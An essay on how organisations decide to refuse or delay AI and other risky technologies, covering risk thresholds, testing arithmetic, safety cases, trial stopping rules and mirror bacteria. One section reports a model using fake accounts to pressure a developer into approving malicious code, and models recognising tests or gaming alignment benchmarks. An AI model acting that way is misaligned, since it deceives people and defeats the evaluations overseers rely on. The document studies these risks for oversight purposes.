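A sponsor will object that without the AI tool, 120 frauds go uncaught, or that without a medical system, patients die whom it would have saved. The objection is sound, and the table already accounts for it. "No checks" scores zero only because the other rows are measured against it, so the "recovered" column shows the benefit the office gives up by doing nothing. Rejecting the tool in favour of no checks forgoes 180,000 in recoveries and avoids 274,000 in costs and harm. Rejecting it in favour of the rule forgoes only 30,000 in recoveries, because the rule catches only somewhat fewer frauds. Adding the 180,000 again as a "cost of inaction" would count it twice.

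When more is at stake, the same sums can favour building. Here are the net results if each caught fraud recovers more and everything else stays the same:

| Option | 1,500 recovered per fraud | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | −94,000 | +326,000 | +926,000 |
| Random checks | −232,000 | −197,000 | −147,000 |
| Simple rule | +25,000 | +375,000 | +875,000 |
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each fraud caught is worth 5,000, the tool is much better than doing nothing but worse than the rule. Above 7,450, it is better than the rule, because the 20 extra frauds it catches are worth more than the extra expense and harm. At 10,000, refusing the tool would forgo 926,000 a year if the office did nothing instead, and 51,000 if it used the rule. An evaluator who recommends refusal should state the amount forgone and the alternative it assumes. For a medical system, the column would count patients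 treated in time, and the evaluator would have to state how many patients would go untreated if the system were refused.

Refusing to build a system would sometimes have given up a real benefit. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* cites Mashiat and colleagues (2025), who found that outreach to prevent evictions worked substantially better when it targeted individuals rather than neighbourhoods. A city that applied the presumption against predictive systems without considering the evidence for this one could have left tenants without help. A developer who wants to rebut the presumption should offer a comparison of this kind.

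The forgone benefit has to be estimated from the system's measured performance, but sponsors often have only the vendor's figures. In 2017 Epic, a large US health technology company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Wang and colleagues recount that hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before an outside study in 2021 put its AUC at 0.63, and that Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. A hospital that turned the tool down in 2017 would have given up much less benefit than Epic's figures implied.

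A verdict of "not yet" also causes losses. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026) gives the example of a hospital with more seriously ill patients than beds equipped for close monitoring. Doctors can assign the beds using what they already know, or wait for test results that would show who would benefit most, but they lose some chances to help while they wait. The loss from a delay depends on what people do in the meantime. Suppose each fraud is worth 10,000 and the benefits office tests the tool for six months before adopting it. The delay costs 463,000 if the office makes no checks during that time, and 25,500 if it uses the clerk's rule.

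## The evidence needed to refuse, and to refuse for good

The benefits office could turn down the AI tool with some confidence because it knew how often the tool was wrong and roughly what each mistake cost. Evaluators usually know less. They may have a few hundred test results for a system that will make millions of decisions, or a developer's assurance about a disaster that has never happened. How much evidence they need depends on their reason for refusing, and there are four:

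- The system does not work.
- Nobody can reduce its harms enough.
- Its purpose is unacceptable even if it works.
- Nobody has shown that it is safe.

### What each ground requires

It is easiest to show that a system does not work. The evaluator needs a target fixed in advance and a sample of real cases, which can be small, in which the system misses it. In the benefits example, about 28 percent of the tool's flags had to be correct for it to break even. Suppose the office checks 30 flags at random and finds only two correct. A tool that met the target would do that badly only about four times in a thousand, so the office can refuse this one after a few days' work.

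Refusing a system because of its harms requires evidence about the harm that remains after the best available safeguards, which safety engineers call residual risk. Testing the unprotected system is not enough, because the sponsor will reply that a fix is coming. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the usual order of work in safety engineering. Engineers remove the hazard if they can. If not, they make the harm less likely or less severe and document the remaining risk, which a named "risk owner" then accepts or pays to reduce further. One of the paper's examples is a language model that has learned about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from its training text. The developer cannot remove the hazard completely because the text is too vast, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, finds that this training is imperfect, and adds more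 guardrails. An evaluator who wants to stop the model has to show that the risk is still too high with all these safeguards in place, and that the next one would not reduce it enough.

An evaluator who objects to a system's purpose needs evidence of what the system is for and who will use it, and a rule that forbids that use, such as a law, a professional code or the organisation's own policy. Test results have little bearing on this kind of objection. Under the American Institute of Architects' rule against designing execution chambers, for example, a critic only has to show that the building is one. Without a rule, the sponsor can dismiss the objection as one evaluator's opinion.

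When nobody has shown that a system is safe, the evidence for refusing it is a gap in the case for its safety. The evaluator lists the claims that must be true for the system to be safe and identifies those without adequate support. The list has to be specific, because anyone can say that a system needs more testing. Whether a gap justifies refusal depends on how low the risk must be and who has to prove that it is that low.

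### How low the risk has to be

Let B be the benefit of building the system if it succeeds, L the loss if it fails, and p the probability of failure. B and L are measured against the best alternative, so choosing that alternative scores zero.

Expected value of building = (1 − p) × B − p × L

This falls below zero, and the evaluator should refuse, when:

p > B ÷ (B + L)

The threshold is 50 percent if the loss would equal the benefit, 1 percent if it would be 99 times the benefit, and 0.01 percent if it would be 9,999 times the benefit.

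In the formula, a loss to one person is cancelled by an equal gain to another. An evaluator who thinks ruin should count for more than that will refuse at a lower probability. The formula also stops being useful if L has no limit, because any risk at all would then mean refusal. Feakins and colleagues run into this problem with existential catastrophe, where even a negligible probability multiplies a seemingly infinite harm. They turn to a principle from UK safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer keeps reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The remaining risk could still be too high to accept, so an evaluation that can end in refusal also needs an upper limit on risk.

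Testing can show that a failure rate is below a limit, but lower limits require many more tests. A system that fails in a fraction p of uses will pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 percent, that probability drops below 5 percent at 299 tests, so about 300 tests without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the system fails once, the evaluator needs about 470 tests in total to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

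These are failure rates per use. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one failure over the system's whole life. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in its first 10,000 uses. Keeping that chance below 1 percent requires a failure rate of about one in a million, and showing that the rate is that low takes about three million tests without a failure.

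Testing alone cannot show that a model meets a limit strict enough for the worst harms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample limit under which a highly capable general-purpose model must have less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without such an event to show that the model meets this limit.

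### When passing tests proves little

The counts hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single test than to 300. A system can pass thousands of independent tests and still fail in practice because its users, data or setting differ from those tested, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis tool.

A model that can detect tests creates a worse problem. Suppose it detects nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do otherwise. Only 30 of 300 passes are then informative, and they rule out failure rates above about 10 percent, not 1 percent. If the model detects every test, no number of passes is evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

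Evaluators of the most capable models already face this difficulty. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model from the AI company Anthropic used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested. Until someone settles that, evaluators can't fully count the better results as evidence that the newer models are safer. The bad result is still informative, because recognising a test is much more likely to hide a fault than to create one.

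Anthropic acknowledges in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, had its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, over the same issue. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, which test whether it behaves as its developers intend, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game them.

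### Who has to prove it

Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 1 percent and a system has passed 100 good tests without a failure. That record rules out a failure rate above about 3 percent. The true rate could be 2 percent, which is too high, or zero. The evaluator therefore refuses the system if the builder has to prove it safe, but lets it through if critics have to prove it dangerous.

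One reason to put the burden of proof on the builder is that it has the system, the data and the money for tests, while the people at risk often don't know the system exists. Those who do find out may need a long lawsuit to challenge it, as in Idaho. The builder also gets much of the benefit, while other people bear much of the harm. And if a company can release any system that nobody has proved dangerous, it has an incentive not to look for dangers.

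There are serious objections to requiring builders to prove that a system is safe. A builder can never prove that a system will do no harm, so a strict enough standard would stop every system, including those that save lives. The people a rejected system would have saved are hard to identify and rarely complain, so a regulator may hear only about the harmful systems it approved. Large companies can afford 30,000 tests, but small ones often can't. The rule also protects existing practices that may never have been tested. For example, a hospital's current way of choosing patients might fail any standard the hospital sets for a new model.

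The burden of proof should usually fall on the builder when a failure would be severe and hard to reverse and the people at risk have not agreed to bear it, because a mistaken approval then does far more harm than a mistaken refusal. When a system only offers people help they can easily stop using, asking critics for evidence of harm is more reasonable. Either way, the builder should have to prove that the risk is below a stated limit, not that it is zero, and current practice should face the same test.

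### Safety cases

A safety case, as Buhl and colleagues explain, sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for thinking that the risk from a system is acceptable under stated conditions of use. The developer carries the burden of proof, because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The developer writes the case, an internal or independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The UK nuclear industry introduced safety cases formally in 1965. They spread to other industries after a series of accidents led critics to argue that fixed design rules did not push companies to examine the safety of the whole system.

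A safety case has four parts. The objective states the limit, such as the one in 10 million. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, the evidence supports each claim, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer argues that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries, and allows a margin for later improvements. Once further training or better tools use up that margin, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

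A safety case helps an evaluator who may need to refuse, because a missing step in an argument is easier to spot than a gap in a set of test results. But Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say they give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In their view, most safety cases for advanced AI are written after development and argue that a system is safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument. They want a safety case to begin before development,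 continue until the developer retires the system, and cover the choice of design and training methods as well as the finished model. They warn that without this, safety cases can become "paper safety", documents that confirm a decision the company has already made. They also criticise a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support it.

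The criticism matters for refusal because a company that starts its safety case only after training can no longer use it to decide whether to build. Buhl and colleagues mostly discuss deployment but say that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin training. Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on how careful development would make up for weak tests. Engineers understand why an engine blade breaks far better than anyone understands why a language model deceives, so a record of sensible decisions provides less assurance about a model than about an engine. The worked example from Feakins and colleagues shows how to organise an argument about deception and weapons knowledge, but it doesn't show that any real model would pass.

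### Accepting a conclusion without adequate evidence

In a review published in October 2026, METR found that Anthropic's argument in its August risk report fell short, but still believed the conclusion. The report covered models up to 15 July and assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued through a chain of claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment it thought more likely. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

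In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

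This review supports carrying on if critics must prove danger, but it would support "not yet" if the builder had to prove safety. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also gets weaker with each more capable model, so evidence of the same quality might not be acceptable a year later.

METR had reached a similar split verdict on a different risk in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little chance of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public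 report that the model had automated a key field. Part of the evidence that the model was safe was therefore available only because people had already been using it for some time, despite the risk.

METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much more access to private information for this review. But according to its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. As a result, outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

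### The value of waiting

Instead of deciding now whether to build or refuse, an organisation can often wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why waiting has value when a decision can't be reversed. An organisation that builds now gives up the chance to act on what it would have learned later, and it should count that loss against building.

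Suppose a system has a 60 percent chance of producing a gain of 100 and a 40 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100. A one-year study would show which outcome would occur, but the delay would reduce the gain to 90.

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 | +20 |
| Wait a year, then build only if the study is favourable | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 | +54 |
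| Never build | 0 | 0 |

The 50 percent threshold applies only when the organisation must choose between building now and never building. If it can wait for a conclusive study, B should be only what it would lose by the delay, which here is 10. The threshold for building now then falls to 10 ÷ (10 + 100), or about 9 percent. The 40 percent chance of failure is below the first threshold but above the second, so the formula favours building now only if the organisation cannot wait.

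This result depends on the study. If the study would be right only 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth about 35, which is still better than building now. If its accuracy would be below about 64 percent, building now is better. If nobody does a study, the organisation faces the same odds a year later with a smaller gain, and building then is worth only 14 on average. An evaluator who recommends "not yet" should therefore say what the organisation will learn, how, and by when.

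The case for waiting also depends on the loss being irreversible. If the organisation could withdraw a failed system quickly and lose only 10, building now would be worth 56, slightly more than waiting. In that case, a trial that the organisation can really stop may be the best study available.

### When "never" is better than "not yet"

Waiting has value only if the organisation might learn something that would change its decision. One reason to say "never" is therefore that no evidence anyone could obtain would reverse the verdict. This applies to detecting criminality from faces, and to cases where the only informative test would be to let the disaster happen.

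Another reason to refuse for good is an objection to the system's purpose, such as Weizenbaum's. Telling the sponsor "not yet" would then mislead them into spending money on improvements that cannot resolve the objection.

A permanent refusal can also be right when keeping the option open is dangerous. Preparing to build something may produce methods, materials or trained staff that let someone else build it, and a finished system in storage can be stolen. If an AI developer worries that a model could escape its control or reach people who would misuse it, the developer has a reason to stop before training, because either could happen to a trained model even if nobody uses it.

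In practice, "never" means that work stops and nobody keeps a team or budget ready, though people can still reopen the question on new grounds.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently tried to refuse a technology, mirror bacteria, long before anyone could build it. Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed building blocks and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Such a bacterium could not evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day assemble one in a laboratory.

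In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* advised against creating mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium could evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might not be able to eat it. The scientists could not rule out that it would spread across ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They based this prediction on what biologists know about existing organisms and about mirror molecules, some of which provoke only weak immune responses in experiments, and they described their analysis as necessarily uncertain.

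They did not have to estimate a precise probability, because both sides of the threshold formula supported refusal. The possible loss (L) was immense and irreversible. The added benefit (B) was small because, although mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. When L is so much larger than B, even a small chance of failure is enough reason to refuse.

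They objected to creating mirror organisms, not to the purpose of the work, and wanted research on mirror molecules and most work on synthetic cells to continue. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that these would not pose extraordinary dangers, which leaves the verdict open to change but puts the burden of proof on the builder. Scientists could gather some of that evidence safely by studying how mirror molecules interact with immune systems. But nobody could observe how a mirror bacterium would spread through the world's ecosystems without releasing one.

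The main reason for refusing so early was the danger of keeping the option open. A laboratory could make its mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but Adamala and colleagues argued that this safeguard could fail through evolution or human error. Once such a bacterium existed, someone could also engineer the safeguard away comparatively easily, and other laboratories could copy the method. Adamala and colleagues therefore wanted the work to stop well before it produced a living cell. They recommended that funders reject work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that governments and scientists prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

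Some of the scientists who warned against mirror life were giving up their own plans. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they included recipients of a three-million-dollar grant from the US National Science Foundation, awarded in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Kate Adamala, a biochemist who had worked towards mirror cells, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the steps needed to build one. Researchers who expected to benefit from a technology are unusually credible when they argue against it, though their change of mind does not prove their predictions right.

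Other researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported near-consensus among scientists but found that preventing mirror life was proving harder than it sounds. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, estimated that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years and described policy discussions as still emerging.

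The refusal has held so far, but nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. It also relies heavily on scientists and funders choosing to comply. In an article for Think Global Health, some of the scientists behind the warning call for durable policy for this reason. They argue that once making mirror bacteria becomes feasible, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person.

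## Writing a procedure that can end in refusal

An organisation should write its rules for refusing AI projects before it has a particular project to consider. Once a project has a sponsor, people will read every proposed rule as a judgement on that project.

### Terms of reference

The first document is the reviewing body's terms of reference, which should list rejection as a possible verdict. West Midlands Police, in England, has had a committee that reviews projects from its data lab since 2019. Under *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee can advise the force to approve a project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. It can also ask for more information. Members who disagree can have their dissent recorded in the minutes, and the force normally publishes the advice.

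The main choice is whether a rejection is binding. In the West Midlands, the committee only advises. The chief constable decides, sometimes together with the elected commissioner who oversees the force, and they ordinarily give the committee reasons if they don't follow its advice. This keeps responsibility with the people who run the force, but makes a rejection much easier to ignore than a binding one. Binding rejections, however, give managers a reason to appoint a docile committee. A reasonable compromise is to let a rejection stand unless a named executive overrules it in writing and publishes the reasons.

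Advice can be enough to stop a project. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes a national policing project to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. The developers shelved it partly because the advisory committee repeatedly objected that 54 percent accuracy was too low. An error in the code turned out to have inflated even that figure. The study is not independent, because Oswald chairs the committee. It found no public document that systematically records whether the police followed the committee's advice on each project.

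A weakness of the West Midlands procedure is that the committee sees a proposal only after the force's executive team has approved it. The committee should see the proposal first.

### Four checkpoints

A project should need a fresh approval at four points:

| Checkpoint | What the team brings | What would mean "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Before data collection | A description of the problem, the alternatives, and a way to tell whether a prediction was right | Nobody can measure the target, or a cheaper alternative would do |
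| Before training | A check of the data, a full budget, and numerical limits for the later stages | The data have serious gaps, or nobody will pay for upkeep |
| Before a pilot | Results on past cases the model has not seen, beside those of current practice and a simple rule | The model does no better than the alternatives |
| Before wider use | Pilot results, set against the limits | The system misses a limit |

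A single review at the start would cost less, but the committee could judge only promises. If the only review came before launch, the committee would have the best evidence, but most of the money would already be spent. Small projects can combine the first two checkpoints. An organisation that buys a finished product should complete both checkpoints before it signs the contract, and should treat a software update that adds an AI feature as a new proposal.

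### How clinical trials stop

Medicine has the most developed rules for stopping something that is already under way. In many large drug trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), describes how one should work:

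1. The company running the trial, called the sponsor, appoints experts who have no part in the trial and no significant financial tie to the company beyond their fee.
2. Before the committee sees any results, and ideally before the first patient enrols, both sides agree a written charter. It lists the recommendations the committee can make and the dates on which it will meet.
3. An independent statistician prepares the results. The sponsor does not see how the treatment groups compare, because that knowledge could influence how it runs the trial.
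4. The committee discusses recruitment and other practical matters with the sponsor in an open session, then compares the groups in a closed one.
5. It recommends that the sponsor continue, modify, suspend or end the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision.

An organisation testing an AI system can copy nearly all of this. Keeping interim results from the developers is especially useful, because developers who see them can adjust the model or lobby for a verdict halfway through. If the organisation wants its refusals to hold, the final step is the weak one, because the sponsor can still carry on after a refusal.

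Looking at results several times can make a false finding more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing. The treated and untreated groups will still differ by chance, and statisticians measure the difference in standard errors, the typical size of such chance variation. If the committee looks only once, at the end, the difference will exceed 1.96 standard errors in either direction 5 percent of the time. If it looks repeatedly and stops whenever the difference passes 1.96, each extra look adds another chance of a false finding. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, the rate of false findings rose above 8 percent with two looks and 11 percent with four.

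The O'Brien-Fleming rule solves this by setting very strict limits early on and relaxing them later. As *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* sets it out, the limit at look k is:

Limit = C × √(K ÷ k)

K is the planned number of looks, and C is a constant chosen to keep the overall rate of false findings at the intended level. For three equally spaced looks and a rate of 5 percent, C is 2.004, so the limits are:

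- **Look 1:** 2.004 × √3 = 3.47 standard errors
- **Look 2:** 2.004 × √1.5 = 2.45 standard errors
- **Look 3:** 2.004 × 1 = 2.00 standard errors

The early limits are strict because an estimate from a third of the patients can vary widely by chance. Stopping at the first look requires an average effect three times as large as would be enough at the end. This strictness keeps the final limit barely above 1.96, so the extra looks only slightly reduce the trial's chance of a positive finding. The main alternative, Pocock's rule, uses the same limit every time, about 2.29 for three looks. That makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach a positive finding at the end.

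A committee can also stop a trial for futility, meaning that it is very unlikely to succeed even if it runs to completion. Stopping spares patients a treatment that probably doesn't work and saves money, at the risk of abandoning one that does. The choice of rule can decide whether a trial stops. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a cancer trial under several designs. At the second look, the treatment's results were almost the same under two of them, but the trial would have stopped for futility under the Pocock design and continued under the O'Brien-Fleming design. A sponsor who could choose the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose whether the trial stopped.

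The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit, and an AI pilot should follow the same rule. The O'Brien-Fleming limits, which require very strong evidence to stop a trial early, are suitable for deciding early that a system works. If a pilot used them for harm too, a dangerous system would keep running until the evidence against it was overwhelming.

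### The case against, the decision and the default

Before the pilot, someone outside the team should write the best case against the project, because reviewers who hear only from its supporters can miss a great deal. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most medical research on people before it starts. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, sent three such boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical product on women. Two rejected it, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. According to the hearing record, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2009), Coast's chair had relied on one doctor's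 recommendation and had not read the full plan.

The critic can be a colleague from another department or an outsider. A colleague knows how the organisation works but may worry about losing a promotion, while an outsider is freer to object but needs time and access. The critic should see the same data as the team and get the same fee whatever the outcome. The critic should not vote, because their job is to argue one side. The FDA advises against putting people with strong known views on a monitoring committee because they may not read the data objectively.

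One named person should then make the decision. A committee vote brings in more expertise but leaves no particular person accountable. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for hospital AI, has a multidisciplinary body authorise each tool and makes a named clinical owner accountable for it. The decision-maker should not be the project's sponsor or anyone whose bonus depends on the launch.

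If the deadline passes without a decision, the answer should be "no" and work should stop. Letting a project go ahead unless someone objects within, say, 30 days prevents a slow committee from holding up useful work, but it also lets a busy committee approve a dangerous system by doing nothing. That rule may be acceptable for minor changes to a system already in use.

The procedure needs a limited exception for emergencies. In the West Midlands, the chief constable can withhold very urgent or sensitive projects from the committee but must tell the commissioner why. An organisation could also set a date when the exception expires and the project goes through the ordinary procedure.

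### Reopening a refusal

The refusal should state what would reopen the case. A fixed waiting period, such as a year, is easy to enforce but lets an unchanged project return. Requiring new evidence about the recorded reason for refusal is better, though someone has to judge whether the evidence is new. A new manager or a bigger budget should not be enough unless the original objection was about support or cost.

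The team should also have to disclose earlier refusals, including those by other bodies. US regulators considered such a requirement in 2002, because researchers could take a rejected study from one review board to another until one approved it. They dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that this either did not happen or was not enough of a problem to justify a rule, though it is hard to see how they could have known that without disclosure.

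### A worked example: an alert for deteriorating patients

A hypothetical hospital wants to know sooner when a patient on an ordinary ward is about to need intensive care. Nurses already score each patient's pulse, breathing and other signs on a chart. Last year the chart missed 30 percent of the patients who deteriorated. A vendor offers an AI alert that it says will miss only 20 percent.

Before data collection, the hospital checks whether it can measure the target. Two doctors separately review 100 old records and agree in 91 cases on whether the patient deteriorated. The hospital had required agreement on at least 85, so the project continues. The alternatives are to keep the chart or to add a second nurse at night.

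**Before training,** the vendor needs the hospital's records to adapt its model. The hospital had decided to stop if more than 10 percent of patients lacked usable readings, and it finds that 6 percent lacked them. It also requires that, in the pilot, the alert miss fewer patients than the chart does and raise at most six false alarms for each correct one, the most the nurses think they can handle.

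These limits are demanding but realistic. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Epic's sepsis tool missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis in an outside test while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospital stays. A hospital needs limits on both false alarms and missed cases, because a tool could meet the first by hardly ever alerting and the second by alerting constantly.

**Before the pilot,** the adapted model misses 21 percent of deteriorating patients in old records not used to train it. The hospital had required 25 percent or less, leaving a margin because models usually do worse in real use. An intensive-care nurse from another hospital writes the case against running the pilot. The model relies partly on how often nurses take readings, and they take more from patients who already worry them. The nurse predicts that the alert will mostly flag patients staff are already watching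 and will do badly at night, when readings are rare. The team replies that the old records included nights. The medical director, the named decision-maker, approves the pilot.

**During the pilot,** the alert runs silently, so staff don't see it. If they did, they might treat a flagged patient in time to prevent the deterioration, and a correct alert would look like a false alarm. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* describes a tool for predicting deterioration in COVID-19 patients. Its developers first ran it without showing clinicians the output, then made it visible in five emergency departments. The paper reports the results for the two periods separately.

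An independent committee looks at the results after 100, 200 and 300 patients have deteriorated. At any look, more than six false alarms per correct alert means refusal. The limits for missed patients are:

| Look | Patients who deteriorated so far | Pass if the alert missed | Refuse if the alert missed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 14 or fewer | 42 or more | 27 |
| 2 | 200 | 44 or fewer | 60 or more | 62 |
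| 3 | 300 | 74 or fewer | 75 or more | Not reached |

The "pass" column uses the O'Brien-Fleming limits. An alert no better than the chart would miss about 30, 60 and 90 patients at the three looks, and to pass, this one has to miss about 16 fewer at each look. The "refuse" column is a futility rule for the first two looks. The alert is refused if its chance of passing at the end is below 10 percent even if it performs exactly as the vendor claims from then on, missing 20 percent. At the third look, anything short of a pass is a refusal, because the vendor has to prove that the alert is better.

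At the first look, the alert has missed 27 patients. An alert with a true miss rate of 30 percent would miss 27 or fewer about three times in ten, so the pilot continues. The sponsor would probably call the result a success if the committee shared it.

At the second look, the alert has missed 62 patients. To pass at the end, it could miss no more than 12 of the next 100. Even if the vendor's claim were right, it would have about a 2.5 percent chance of doing so. The alert has raised five false alarms for each correct one, which is within the limit, so the vendor offers to make it more sensitive. On the pilot's data, the new setting would have missed only 44 patients but raised nine false alarms for each correct alert. The committee recommends refusal and the medical director agrees.

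If the alert had passed, the hospital would have run one more test before using it more widely. It would have compared wards where staff could see the alert with wards where they could not, to find out whether patients did better with it.

### The record and the register

The hospital writes the refusal on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Project | Register number 14, ward deterioration alert |
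| Purpose and data | Warn nurses before a ward patient needs intensive care, using vital signs and blood tests |
| Verdict | Refused. Do not deploy |
| Scope | Not in this form. Covers this model and any retrained version that relies on how often nurses take readings |
| Stage | Pilot, second of three looks |
| Decision | Medical director, 9 March, on the committee's recommendation |
| Rule | Refuse at 60 or more missed of 200, or at more than 6 false alarms per correct alert. Fixed on 2 September, before the pilot |
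| Result | 62 missed of 200, and 5 false alarms per correct alert |
| Fix considered | A more sensitive setting: 44 missed, but 9 false alarms per correct alert |
| Case against | Predicted poor results at night. Of the 62 missed patients, 41 deteriorated at night |
| Benefit given up | None measured, since the chart misses about 60 in 200. About 20 more patients found in every 200 if the vendor's claim were true |
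| Alternative | Keep the chart. Test a second night nurse on two wards |
| Dissent | One committee member wanted to finish the pilot |
| Reopen if | A new version does not depend on the frequency of readings and misses 25 percent or less in old records, by day and by night |
| Shutdown | The vendor's access to patient data ends on 16 March |

The page then goes into a register of every proposal the hospital has considered, including approved and withdrawn ones. Readers need the approvals to calculate how often the hospital refuses. If the register left out withdrawals, a sponsor who expected a refusal could keep the proposal off the record by withdrawing it.

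A public register would help other hospitals that receive the same offer, and would begin to fill the gap in the evidence on early refusals. A private one would make it easier to write frankly about a vendor or a security flaw. The hospital could publish a short entry for each project and keep the details for auditors. The West Midlands committee has a useful rule that its annual statement includes, where applicable, the ratio of undisclosed to disclosed advice.

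### Signs that a procedure can no longer refuse

An auditor can check for five warning signs, mostly from documents the organisation already has.

Moving a threshold after the results arrive is the easiest breach to prove. The auditor compares the thresholds in the dated charter with those in the final report and checks the file's version history for changes in between. The organisation can make such changes harder by depositing the charter with someone outside the team. Thresholds can also drift if the team compares each new version of a model only with the one before it, because several small declines can add up to a large one. *AEGIS*, a system for monitoring medical AI whose possible verdicts include "reject", sets minimum levels of performance and compares each version with a fixed reference.

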